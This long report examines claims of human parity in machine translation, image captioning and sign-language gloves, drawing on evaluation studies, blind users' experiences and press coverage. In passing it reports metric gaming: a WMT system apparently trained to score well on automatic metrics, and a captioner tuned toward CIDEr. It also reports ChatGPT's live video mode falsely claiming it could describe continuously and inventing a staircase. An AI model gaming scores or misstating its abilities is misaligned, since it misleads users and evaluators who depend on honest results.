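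Leaving ties aside, the professionals chose the human version of isolated sentences 86 times out of 189, which is not a significant preference either way. On whole articles, they chose it 104 times out of 178, a significant preference. Too few picks don't fully explain the sentence result, since a true 55-to-45 preference for the human version would very rarely give a count as low as 86. The professionals apparently could not see what was wrong with the machine translation when they saw one sentence at a time.

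In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout (WeChat is a Chinese messaging service). Microsoft's system, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these sentences may find little to object to, but someone who reads the whole article will think it describes three products. The same fault in a hospital leaflet could make patients think that one medicine is three different ones.

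Four other translators, all native speakers of English, saw only the English and chose the better-written version. They preferred the human translation by 106 to 66 even for isolated sentences, and by 99 to 44 for whole articles. Microsoft had asked its raters only about accuracy.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noticed that half of the Chinese sentences in the test were originally written in English. WMT had translated them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. One was originally "A front-row seat to the stunning architecture of the Los Angeles Central Library". From the Chinese version, Microsoft's hired translator produced "Take a look of the astounding architecture" and the system produced "A sneak peek at the stunning architecture", which is better English.

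Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and so easier for a machine to translate. In this test set, the sentences first written in Chinese had a vocabulary about 13% more varied than those translated into Chinese from English. Toral and colleagues asked five people to rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations, then converted the rankings into scores, where higher is better. For text first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. For text first written in English, Microsoft's translation scored slightly higher than the human one, 1.06 against 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

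Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings and found the same pattern. On sentences first written in Chinese, the crowd workers had scored the human translations about five points higher out of 100, a significant difference. This is probably the most damaging result for the parity claim, because it uses Microsoft's raters, scale and translations and excludes only the sentences that should not have been in the test.

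Their second objection was that crowd workers may overlook errors a translator would notice. The two professional translators on their panel scored the human version higher, by 2.25 to 1.20. The other three members, bilingual language-technology researchers, favored it by only 1.32 to 0.94, a difference that was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often. However, the panel had only two professionals, and its non-professionals were not the crowd workers Microsoft had used.

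The third objection was that the evaluation left out context. Toral and colleagues showed raters the sentences in order, with neighbouring sentences visible, but did not run a comparison without context. The evidence on the effect of context comes from Läubli and colleagues.

### How to test for parity

The two teams collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). A bilingual researcher from the teams checked machine and professional translations of 150 sentences without knowing which were which. The researcher found at least one error in 118 of the machine's sentences and 81 of the professional's. The machine made errors with names in 30 sentences and word order in 17, while the professional did so in 16 and one.

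The teams also ordered a second professional translation, from a company that edited its work heavily to make it read well. It left out part of the meaning in 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine. Professional raters who compared the two for accuracy had no significant preference, even when they saw whole articles. As with the transcribers Microsoft and IBM hired, the result depended on which professionals the machine was compared with.

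Läubli, Castilho and colleagues made five recommendations for anyone who wants to test for parity:

- Choose professional translators as raters.
- Have them judge whole documents.
- Ask how well the translation reads as well as how accurate it is.
- Do not edit the human translation so heavily that it loses accuracy.
- Use only texts first written in the language that the system translates from.

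They acknowledged testing only one kind of text in one direction, with at most five raters in any experiment. But a much larger evaluation soon supported their findings. At WMT in 2018, a system that translated English into Czech significantly outscored the human translation. In 2019 the organisers switched to texts originally written in English and let raters see the surrounding document, and the human translation significantly outscored the same system.

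None of the five recommendations covers the number of ratings, so a study could follow all of them and still report parity because it had too few ratings to detect a difference.

Poibeau (2022), in *On “Human Parity” and “Super Human Performance” in Machine Translation Evaluation*, thinks better tests would not justify the term "human parity". Unlike a game of Go, which has a winner, a text has many good translations, and the best one depends on what the reader needs it for. He also complains that researchers state the limits of their results in the body of a paper but not in its title, so the press never mentions them. As an example, he cites the magazine TechRadar, which reported in a headline that Microsoft's AI "translates Chinese-to-English as well as a human translator".

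Parts of his case are now out of date. He argued that systems working sentence by sentence must often guess whether a person is "he" or "she", but current systems can process a whole document. He also wrote that no system had reached parity for any pair of languages, which is hard to reconcile with more recent evaluations. His complaint about headlines does not depend on how well the systems translate.

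### Human work under a machine's name

Poibeau gives another example, the French edition of *Deep Learning*, a well-known textbook. News reports said a computer had translated it in twelve hours. People had first spent about three months on preparation, which included marking passages the system should leave alone and compiling a dictionary of 200 technical terms. Afterwards, people spent ten weeks revising the result. Poibeau says the coverage made this human work invisible, and thinks the project would have been a good advertisement for people and machines working together.

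In September 2018, six months after Microsoft's announcement, a conference interpreter named Bell Wang wrote on the Chinese website Zhihu about a forum in Shanghai where he had worked. A screen beside the stage showed the speeches in Chinese under the name of iFlytek, a Chinese speech technology company. According to Wang, the text was a transcript of what he and his colleague were saying in their booth, but the audience took it for automatic translation.

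iFlytek denied any deception and said that people and machines had been working together. Its speech recognition was real, since software had turned the interpreters' voices into text. But what impressed the audience was presumably the translation, and that came from two people. An organiser who went home convinced might well have booked the software next time without the interpreters, and discovered the difference only in front of an audience that needed them.

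### Where translation stands now

Machine translations have since matched or beaten human ones under much stricter conditions. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that used texts first written in the source language. The organisers picked difficult texts where they could and presented them as documents rather than separate sentences. In most languages, professional translators marked the errors and gave each passage a score out of 100.

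The human translation finished in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat it in ten.

| From English into | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

*(Scores from Kocmi and colleagues. They are not comparable between languages.)*

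In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the machine translation scored higher than the human one, but both scored under 10 out of 100. This parity is of no use to Maasai speakers, and the low human score suggests that something had gone wrong with the translation or the rating.

Human translations have ranked lower against machine translations in recent years. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at WMT evaluations in which experts marked errors in both. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation came first in five of six language pairs. The exception was Chinese to English in 2023, the language pair in Microsoft's claim, where the human translation ranked twelfth of 16. In 2024, a human translation came first in none of the three pairs.

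It seems fair to conclude that the best systems now translate ordinary text between major languages at least as well as the translators whom WMT hires. Those translators' work is not the highest human standard. Kocmi and colleagues note that it does not necessarily get the checking that a sworn translation for a court would. Kim and colleagues report that experts found errors in 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair.

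Buyers who rely on automatic scores can choose a system that translates very poorly. In 2025 the system Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic score for Egyptian Arabic, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it to score well on automatic metrics.

The newest systems still make mistakes that a person would not. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that most leading systems mistranslate. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although only men can hold that record. Contributors had to find inputs on which at least eight of ten machine translations failed, so the collection doesn't measure how often such mistakes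 occur in ordinary use.

Machine translations of more typical material leave little to criticise. Zouhar and colleagues reprint a passage about a racehorse "travelling beautifully" from WMT's 2026 test. Human raters gave GPT-5.6 Sol's Czech version 100 and the human translator's 90. They gave 70 to Google Translate's version, in which the horse was going on a journey, but an automatic metric scored it highest of the four translations.

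### Patients

WMT's organisers choose texts that raters can judge without specialist knowledge, which leaves out most of medicine and law. Conversation is also harder to translate than writing. In 2025 the best system for Estonian scored 97 on fiction and 71 on speech, probably because it had to translate the speech from an automatic transcript that contained errors. An interpreting app in a consulting room also has to work from an imperfect transcript.

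Several American teams have tested translations of discharge instructions, the sheets that tell patients what to do after they leave hospital. Brewster and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation*, compared both systems with professional translators. The systems did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese, but they did worse in Haitian Creole and made more errors that could have harmed a child.

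For *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira and colleagues (2021) had volunteers judge 400 translations. Google Translate kept the overall meaning in 94% of cases for Spanish, 82% for Chinese, 68% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. One Armenian translation replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile" in an instruction about what to take for pain. A patient would notice that mistake, but would not notice an incorrect dose in a fluent sentence.

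The earliest of the three, *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Khoong et al., 2019), used 647 sentences from the real discharge instructions of 100 patients. Google Translate was accurate for 92% of the sentences in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. The researchers judged that 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese ones, or about 50 sentences, could cause significant harm.

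All three studies tested systems older than today's, and the error rates for Spanish and Chinese have very likely fallen since. It is harder to guess whether the rate for Armenian has. WMT (2026) added Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh to its 2026 evaluation.

A hospital also has to consider what the patient would get otherwise. If a professional translation takes two days and she is going home this afternoon, she may get only an English sheet without machine translation. A nurse can have the system translate its version back into English, but this is a weak check, because a system that confuses two words in one direction may confuse them again in the other and produce an English sentence with no visible error.

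A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services allows hospitals to use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review it if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex or technical language. Most discharge instructions would meet at least one of those conditions. The department issued the rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the decision did not concern translation.

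The rule makes no exception for systems that have reached parity on a benchmark. As translations improve, reviewers will find less to correct, and hospitals will have a stronger case for exempting some languages from review. On the evidence so far, that case is much stronger for Spanish than for Haitian Creole.

### Asylum seekers

Asylum officers and judges look for contradictions between an applicant's accounts, so a small mistranslation can make an honest person look like a liar. *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (Rest of World, 2023) describes a Pashto-speaking refugee whose claim a US court turned down because her written application did not match her interviews. She had told interviewers that she went through certain events alone, but the application said "we". A translator who took up the case found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we".

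That sentence would have passed Microsoft's 2018 test as fluent English, though a rater might have taken off a few points for the pronoun. The applicant could not read the English, and the court had no reason to doubt the translation.

Sometimes the applicant doesn't know that a machine is involved. In 2019 ProPublica reported that a US immigration manual instructed officers to use free online services such as Google Translate to read refugees' social media posts. Google itself advised that its service could not replace human translators. If a joke was mistranslated as a threat, the refugee would have had no chance to explain it.

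## Image description: the 2020 parity claim and blind users

Image captioning, in which an AI system writes a sentence describing a photograph, is the last parity on Huang's list. When Microsoft announced the result in October 2020, it was building the system into Seeing AI, its free app that describes photographs, objects and printed text to blind people.

### From the paper to the headlines

The result comes from *VIVO* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Microsoft researchers who tested their system on nocaps, short for "novel object captioning at scale". The photographs in this benchmark contain nearly 400 kinds of object that rarely or never appear in the captioned photographs used to train the systems. For example, a system trained on captions about dogs and couches might have to describe an accordion. The researchers first trained their system on photographs labelled with single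 words, which are much easier to collect than full captions, and then on captioned photographs of everyday scenes.

They compared its captions with human ones on about 10,600 photographs, using two automatic scores called CIDEr and SPICE. Higher is better on both.

| Objects in the photograph | System, CIDEr | People, CIDEr | System, SPICE | People, SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 89.0 | 80.6 | 12.9 | 15.0 |
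| Some of each | 87.8 | 84.6 | 12.6 | 14.7 |
| Unfamiliar | 80.1 | 91.6 | 11.1 | 14.2 |
| All photographs | 86.6 | 85.3 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

The system scored 1.3 points higher than people on CIDEr overall, but lower on SPICE in every comparison. Its CIDEr lead came from photographs that contained familiar objects. On photographs with only unfamiliar objects, which the benchmark was designed to test, people scored 11.5 points higher.

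Hu and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their system had "surpassed the human CIDEr score". That is true, and a specialist would know to check the table for the other score, SPICE. Microsoft's article for the general public left out the score's name and said, citing the paper, that the system's captions on nocaps were "more descriptive and accurate" than those written by people. But CIDEr measures similarity of wording rather than accuracy, and people scored higher on SPICE, which comes closer to measuring descriptive detail. The headline of Microsoft's notice to its Azure customers then dropped the comparison of captions and announced human parity in image captioning, though the text below it named the benchmark.

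The public article showed some care by saying "in many cases" and including the warning about imperfect results. However, that warning only concerns occasional mistakes, so a blind reader could take it seriously and still believe that a person describing the same photographs would make more mistakes.

Some press coverage simplified the claim further, such as PetaPixel's *Microsoft's New Image Captioning AI is More Accurate than Humans* (2020). The Next Web's *Microsoft's image-captioning AI is pretty darn good at describing pictures* (2020) was better, and repeated two cautions that Harsh Agrawal, one of the creators of the nocaps benchmark, had given another outlet. He said that the scores "only roughly correlate with human preferences" and that nocaps covers a small percentage of the things a picture can show.

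The system was nonetheless a large improvement on what blind people had been using. Microsoft reported that it did twice as well on another benchmark as the model its products had used since 2015. The old model had captioned one photograph as a person at a table using a laptop, and the new one correctly identified the object as a microscope. A headline claiming only this improvement would have been true, and useful to anyone who had given up on Seeing AI's descriptions.

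### How the two scores work

To calculate CIDEr, a program compares the caption's wording with several captions that people wrote for the same photograph. It breaks each caption into single words and runs of two, three and four words. It gives more weight to those that are rare in the whole collection, so that "accordion" counts for far more than "on a", and then averages the overlap with each human caption. Scores can go well above 100, so they are not percentages. (The weighting may be why people scored best on unfamiliar objects. When several people write "accordion", they share a word that counts for a lot.)

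SPICE ignores wording as far as it can and compares content. A program turns the captions into lists of simple facts: which objects are there, what they are like and how they relate to each other. Let P be the share of the new caption's facts that also appear in the human captions, and R the share of the human captions' facts that the new caption includes. Then

SPICE = 2PR / (P + R)

which researchers usually multiply by 100.

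*Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what CIDEr can miss. A photograph shows a broken fire hydrant flooding a street, with a rainbow in the spray. The machine caption "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street" scored 139.2. Another machine caption, identical except for "spraying" instead of "spewing", scored 205.2. A human-written caption that also mentioned the damage and the rainbow scored 120.5, the lowest of the three.

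SPICE compares a caption with the reference captions and makes no use of the photograph itself. Suppose the reference captions for the same picture contain eight facts, including the damage and the rainbow, and the machine's caption contains the other six. Then P = 1 and R = 6/8, so the machine scores 0.86, and a caption with all eight facts scores 1. If none of the reference captions mentions the damage or the rainbow, there are only six facts to match. The machine then scores 1, and the caption with all eight facts drops to 0.86 because it includes two true facts that the reference captions omit.

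The SPICE scores on nocaps therefore don't prove that people wrote the better captions. Kasai and colleagues had four members of their team rate human and machine captions of 500 everyday photographs from 1 to 5, without knowing where each caption came from. People's captions averaged 4.56 and the best system's 4.25, and the gap was widest in how much of the important content the captions covered. Yet the same system scored higher than people on both CIDEr (141.8 to 111.5) and SPICE (26.4 to 23.7). The photographs and systems differed from those in Microsoft's test, and the raters were all sighted. But if both metrics can rank captions in the opposite order to careful readers, neither is good evidence that a system's captions are "accurate".

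Developers can also train a system to do well on a score. The nocaps system went through a final round of training that rewards captions for a higher automatic score, normally CIDEr itself. On a separate set of 4,500 photographs, this raised its CIDEr score from 85.3 to 88.3, above the human score of 87.1. The people who wrote the human captions were presumably trying to describe the picture rather than to get a high score. The system's SPICE score rose from 12.2 to 12.4.

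### The photographs blind people take

The nocaps photographs come from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and most of the photographers were presumably sighted. A blind person who wants to know what is in a tin may photograph half of the label, upside down and out of focus, with a thumb over the brand name. Researchers can study such pictures in VizWiz, which began as a service where blind people sent photographs to paid workers and asked questions about them. It is now a public dataset with five captions by sighted people for each photograph.

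*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The test used 1,859 photographs of food, medicines and household goods, selected from VizWiz. A caption counted as correct only if it got the product, the brand and the variety right, because a person with a nut allergy needs to know which kind of granola bar she is holding.

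| Model | Clear photographs | Blurred, rotated or otherwise flawed | Several flaws at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 75% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 71% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86% | 44% | 36% |
| Molmo 72B | 87% | 36% | 28% |

Blind people took all these photographs, including the clear ones, so the results in the first column are a considerable achievement. The fall in the second column is hard to blame on unusable photographs, because Garg and colleagues kept only pictures in which they could identify the product themselves, sometimes after searching online for the packaging. They also left out everything that most sighted captioners had found unrecognisable.

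Some of the errors were harmless, such as leaving out the word "chewy" on a box of sweets. Others would have been very hard to suspect. Given a blurred photograph of a tin of kidney beans, Gemini described a tin of sliced strawberries in syrup, with a different brand's logo and a picture of strawberries under the lettering. Newer models very likely handle blur better than these four from 2024 and 2025, but a test on clear photographs would not show whether they do, because GPT-4.1 already had almost no room to improve on those.

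Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use AI to describe images. About three quarters used it at least weekly to identify products. Roughly two thirds said they would mostly use AI alone for food labels, toiletries and unknown objects at home, even though apps such as Be My Eyes connect blind people by video with sighted volunteers. More than half preferred AI when personal privacy mattered most, but more than half leaned towards human help when safety did.

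Medicine labels only partly fit that pattern. About 45% of respondents said they would mostly rely on AI alone to read them, although several apps warn against it. AI had given one respondent medicine names completely different from those on the packet. Another noticed that a course of tablets was taking far too long to finish, and phoned the pharmacy. The most common complaint, however, was about omissions. One woman wanted to know the colour of a lipstick, and the AI read her everything on the packaging except the colour's name.

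### How blind users catch mistakes

Before Microsoft's parity claim, MacLeod, Morris and colleagues had studied blind people's trust in captions. For *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), they observed six blind people reading tweets with automatic captions, some of which didn't fit the text. The participants tended to trust the captions and imagine details that would explain the mismatch. In a second experiment, 100 blind and visually impaired people read captions with different wording. Those told that a caption might well be wrong were more likely to blame it for a mismatch, while those told that it was probably right were more likely to assume they were missing some detail.

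The misunderstanding a wrong caption causes can also be hard to correct. In *Toward Scalable Social Alt Text*, Salisbury, Kamar and Morris (2017) added conversations with sighted assistants, who could answer questions about the picture. The captions had often misled people so badly that even these conversations did not correct the misunderstanding. The captions in both studies came from systems much weaker than today's, so the findings reveal little about how often current descriptions are wrong. They are more useful as evidence of what people do with a wrong description that is worded confidently.

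By autumn 2023, when Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind users for *Misfitting With AI* (2024), the participants were much more suspicious. They advised beginners to learn the apps' weaknesses by playing with them where a mistake would do no harm. One participant had tried Be My AI, the automatic description feature in Be My Eyes, in a familiar bar, and it listed brands the bar did not sell.

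Participants made many of their checks with other senses. When an app suggested that a package from the freezer was an ice pop, one participant could feel corn on the cob through the cellophane. Another shook tins to tell beans from tomatoes, and another knew a lavender shirt by its material when the app called it light blue. For important things, they asked a sighted person they trusted. Occasionally they doubted a description that was correct. A teacher doubted Be My AI's description of a vending machine in the staff room, having never come across one in a school, until a colleague confirmed that it was there.

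Checks like these work best when the user already partly knows the answer. An app announced a deadline of October 1st for a work document dated "10/01", but the date was January 10th. If the app had read out the digits, the user could have considered both dates, but it gave only one, in a sentence that sounded sensible. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind people tested an object recogniser on common groceries and caught only about half of its mistakes, even with repeated attempts.

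Users also commonly check a description by putting the same photograph through two apps. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) builds on this habit by presenting several AI descriptions of one image together, so that a user can notice where they disagree. Disagreement is a good reason for doubt, but agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT, which were among the most popular tools in Garg and colleagues' survey, all used the same class of OpenAI model. If two apps each got a quarter of poor photographs wrong independently, both would fail on only about 6% of them, whereas two apps using the same model could both fail on nearly the full quarter.

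*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a study from the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University that tested 13 freely available models on tasks suggested by visually impaired people. Some of the images did not contain enough information for a reliable answer, and the models should have declined to answer, but they often answered anyway. Anders Søgaard, one of the lead researchers, said that the models gave their most confident answers to the most difficult questions.

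MacLeod and colleagues had recommended showing users how confident the system was, but no commercial app for blind people did so when Alharbi and colleagues did their interviews. Some participants thought a low confidence rating would let them discard a bad result quickly, while others did not want yet more information to listen to. Participants also wanted a way to contest a result from within the app. One owned a T-shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a crowned dancer from Cambodian tradition, and the app had described the dancer as an animal.

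### The taxi video

OpenAI also claimed parity in describing images to blind people. *Be My Eyes*, a page about its GPT-4 model, described an AI "virtual volunteer" that could provide "the same level of context and understanding as a human volunteer", which became Be My AI. The pilot started in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers. By September, according to OpenAI, 16,000 people were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. This usage suggests that people found the tool useful, but it isn't evidence of parity with volunteers.

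On 13 May 2024 OpenAI presented a newer model, GPT-4o, that could talk with a user about live video from a phone. In one of the launch videos, Andy Lane, a blind man in London, asks it what the ducks on a lake are doing, and later has it tell him when a taxi is coming so he can hail it. The same day, blind people discussed the launch on AppleVis, a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, in a thread started by Gokul (2024), *OpenAI live stream discussion*. Lane joined the thread and answered questions.

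Lane's account is the best evidence of what the video showed. He wrote that he had told the AI to say nothing until it saw a taxi, and that it did as he asked. He believed it was receiving between two and four images a second. At one point he worried that it had forgotten, and it replied that it was still looking and that the only car to pass had not been a taxi. It also noticed his guide dog without prompting. Lane disclosed that he was there to shoot footage for OpenAI's launch, that the fast responses needed a perfect network connection, and that the model "still hallucinates occasionally". He was also deeply moved to have understood what was happening in front of him at the lake "without someone having to tell me".

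Other blind people in the thread immediately thought of uses. One was tired of standing on the pavement while his ride-share driver sat in a parked car a few feet away, each waiting for the other. Others wanted help finding a friend in a crowd or checking a floor for stains. Many asked how to switch the feature on, and some paying subscribers searched the app for a camera button that wasn't there yet.

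OpenAI released live video in ChatGPT on 12 December 2024, seven months after the demonstration. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds live video and screen sharing to Advanced Voice Mode* reported that it went first to business teams and most individual subscribers, and that individual subscribers in Europe had to wait longer. Be My Eyes, the app that blind viewers associated with the video, still did not have the feature at that point. In March 2025 its chief executive, Mike Buckley, faced questions about the "much-hyped" feature in Double Tap's *Be My Eyes CEO Talks Mac OS App & 'That' Video* (2025), an episode of a show about technology for blind people.

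A month later, the live video feature was still unavailable. *When is be my eyes going to get the live feature*, an AppleVis thread started by Oliver (2025), includes two reports that Buckley regretted releasing the video because OpenAI then took so long to make the feature available. One person in the thread preferred to wait for something that would not mislead blind users, and several guessed that live video needed too much computing power. Oliver thought OpenAI had been using blind people to make a new product look virtuous "without actually giving us the product".

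Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, tested the version released to the public. Eight blind or low-vision people used it to identify groceries, find an umbrella and get around unfamiliar buildings, with two researchers beside them for safety. The taxi scene had depended on the AI speaking up at the right moment. All eight participants tried to get it to do this, and none succeeded. One man asked it to tell him when it could read the label on a spice bottle. It said it would, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle a full turn. A woman looking for the umbrella had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times.

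Worse, when participants asked whether the system could describe things continuously, it said it could. Its directions were mostly wrong or vague. It told one woman there was a staircase behind her, but the camera was not pointing there and there was no staircase. It also kept asking people to look for signs or read labels themselves. When the video mode started, an on-screen message warned users not to rely on it for live navigation or for decisions affecting their health or safety. The message disappeared quickly, and screen readers, which read on-screen text aloud to blind people, could not read it.

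The same participants got real help from ChatGPT. It correctly picked out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa from three similar ones, and guided a man who has been blind since birth to tilt a label out of the glare. A woman with a little usable sight could not make out a building's glass doors, so she asked for another landmark. It suggested heading for the brightest area, and she found the entrance by following the light and listening for people coming in. Participants treated what it told them as one clue to combine with a cane, their hearing and their own sense of direction. They complained that its friendly, fluent voice made it seem to deserve more trust than that, and one said it gave "that false sense of security".

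Reports on AppleVis from early 2025 were similarly mixed. A woman named Tara walked round her flat with the camera on, and the descriptions got everything right except the settings on her washing machine. They even got the contents of her fridge right, but she had to keep prompting for them. In one session, ChatGPT guided another user, Gokul, along a row of hanging clothes unprompted, repeating "further left" until he reached the right place. He found it incredible, but it never happened again after that session.

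The taxi video was most likely genuine but showed a system that worked differently from the one customers later received. Lane had no obvious reason to invent his account, and Gokul's wardrobe suggests that the ability to speak unprompted existed in some form. A viewer could not have known that the product would lack the ability shown in the video.

Hidde, an accessibility blogger, raised another objection in *Inspiration porn*, a post named after the practice of presenting disabled people as inspiring for the benefit of everyone else. Hidde found the demonstration impressive but noticed that OpenAI had published the video without captions, which excluded deaf viewers. Tyler, a member of the AppleVis editorial team, wrote on the site that he was more concerned about employers. He would not base professional decisions on descriptions he could not verify, and he feared that employers who believed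 in the technology would stop providing information in a form that blind staff can use directly. Paul Meyer's employer had made much the same mistake with automatic captions.

### Since the demonstration

Many blind people now use image descriptions in their daily lives. Buckley announced in Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation* that Be My Eyes now has more than a million blind and low-vision users. Google has released a live description feature for blind and low-vision Android users (Digital Matters, *Guided Vision in Gemini Live*, 2026).

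Some users benefit from hearing what is around them, even when they don't need help with labels or navigation. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur’s AI app helps others ‘see’ the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) describes a safari in Kenya taken by Karen Morad, a 16-year-old from Cairo who had lost her sight five years earlier. She wore camera glasses running ScribeMe, an app her brother had developed, which continuously described the animals, how far away they were and what they were doing. She had thought this would never be possible, and said, "I could truly see."

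Others ask about their own appearance, which they may never have been able to do in private. According to *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors*, the head of Envision, which makes a description app, was surprised by how many customers use it for make-up and clothes. The answers can be unkind. An app told the journalist Milagros Costabel that she might look more beautiful by her culture's standards if her jaw were "less elongated". A friend could tell her whether her lipstick was smudged, but nobody can check a judgment about her beauty against the photograph.

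Newer tools also have almost the opposite fault to the short, generic captions of 2020. Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand*, reports on a University of Maryland study which found that Be My AI often gives blind users a long answer instead of the particular detail they need. A sighted reader can skim a long description for the expiry date, but someone using a screen reader may have to listen to most of it. CIDEr and SPICE scores would not reflect this problem, because both metrics compare a caption with other captions, regardless of what the user wanted to know.

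## Sign language translation: gloves, avatars and demonstrations

For people whose first language is a sign language, captions are a poor substitute, as two deaf federations pointed out in their statement on relay calls. Inventors have built gloves and cameras for them that turn signing into speech or text, and avatars, animated figures that sign what somebody has said or written. Sign language isn't on Huang's list of parities. The claims about it mostly use the word "translates", which suggests much more than many of the devices could do.

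### What a translator has to capture

American Sign Language (ASL) has its own vocabulary and grammar, and signers use the face, the body and the space around them as well as their hands. The signs for LATE and NOT-YET differ only in facial expression. Raising the eyebrows can make a statement a question, and turning the torso can mark a quotation.

Signers can also express several things at once. In Sixth Tone's *The Promise and Pitfalls of China's AI Sign Language Interpreters* (2025), Zheng Xuan, a Deaf professor in China, gives the example of a single action that can mean "a person walks into a room". She also cites a finding that half the signs in Chinese Sign Language have no corresponding Chinese word, so a program that swaps signs for words one at a time would often have no word to output.

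Recognising isolated signs is a much easier task. A person makes one sign, and the software picks the closest match from a fixed list. It needs no grammar because there is no sentence. A basic system with 50 signs on its list will answer with one of those 50 whatever the person does.

By a rough count, a glove that senses only how the fingers bend also misses about three quarters of the movement in signing. In *AI enabled sign language recognition and VR space bidirectional communication*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined the movements in an ASL guidebook. Hand movements made up 43%, and the rest involved the face, elbows and shoulders. Finger bending made up 56% of the hand movements, or about 24% of the total.

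Wen and colleagues put extra sensors on the wrists, fingertips and palm of their gloves. They trained their software on 80 recordings of each of 50 words, and it identified 91.3% of the remaining recordings correctly. It could also recognise sentences that used familiar words in a new order, with an average accuracy of 86.67%. This was progress, because earlier gloves had generally recognised only single signs, but the new gloves still could not distinguish LATE from NOT-YET.

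### UCLA's glove and its 660 signs

In June 2020, the Samueli School of Engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the press release *Wearable-Tech Glove Translates Sign Language into Speech in Real Time*. It described a pair of gloves with stretchable sensors along each finger, connected to a phone that spoke about one word per second. Four deaf ASL users tested the gloves, repeating each gesture 15 times. They also wore sensors between the eyebrows and beside the mouth to capture facial expressions. According to the release, the system "recognized 660 signs", including every letter of the alphabet and the numbers 0 to 9.

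The real vocabulary was probably 11. Wen and colleagues, who were working on a similar device, describe the UCLA system as recognising 11 signs, a mixture of numbers, letters and a word. If four people make 11 signs 15 times each, the number of recordings is

4 × 11 × 15 = 660

*A Wearable Sign-to-Speech Translation System*, the research team's account, describes 660 hand gestures that the team "acquired and successfully analysed", which suggests 660 recordings rather than 660 different signs. It reports an accuracy of 98.63%, or about nine mistakes if that figure covers all the recordings. This is a good result for choosing among 11 signs, where random guessing would be right 9% of the time, but it is very far from translating a language.

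In *Glove developed by UCLA researchers translates American Sign Language to speech*, Danesh (2020) wrote in the student newspaper that the glove could analyse "up to 660 different gestures", about 60 times its likely vocabulary. NPR's *UCLA Scientist Develops Gloves That Translate Sign Language* introduced it as the same concept as Google Translate. The research team counted more than 200 media outlets covering the work.

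Jun Chen, who led the project, hoped signers could use the glove to talk to non-signers "without needing someone else to translate for them". He said a commercial version would need a larger vocabulary and faster translation. That was a fair caution, but it made the remaining work sound like improving what the glove already did, when nobody had yet shown that it could translate a sentence.

Some deaf researchers doubted that anyone needed the glove. The Independent's *New glove translates sign language to speech in real time* reports that Gabrielle Hodge of University College London told CNN it was redundant, because deaf people already type on their phones, write on paper or gesture clearly. Fox News quoted Julie Hochgesang, a linguist at Gallaudet University in Washington, D.C., who uses ASL, as saying that signing gloves "put the communication burden on deaf people". Even with a perfect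 glove, the deaf person would have to wear the equipment and would still have no way to understand the hearing person's reply.

### Demonstrations without a false sentence

Four years before the UCLA glove, two students at the University of Washington had won a prize for gloves called SignAloud, which the university's news office promoted as a translation device. Their video showed signing and the gloves' English output. Jeremy Quiroga, a Deaf interpreter who teaches ASL in Seattle, said he did not understand the signing until he turned on the captions. Another Deaf viewer thought that signers would have to rearrange ASL into English word order for the gloves to work. Most hearing viewers understood only the English, so they could not have noticed either problem. Linguists at the university criticised its publicity rather than the students, and both students endorsed the criticism.

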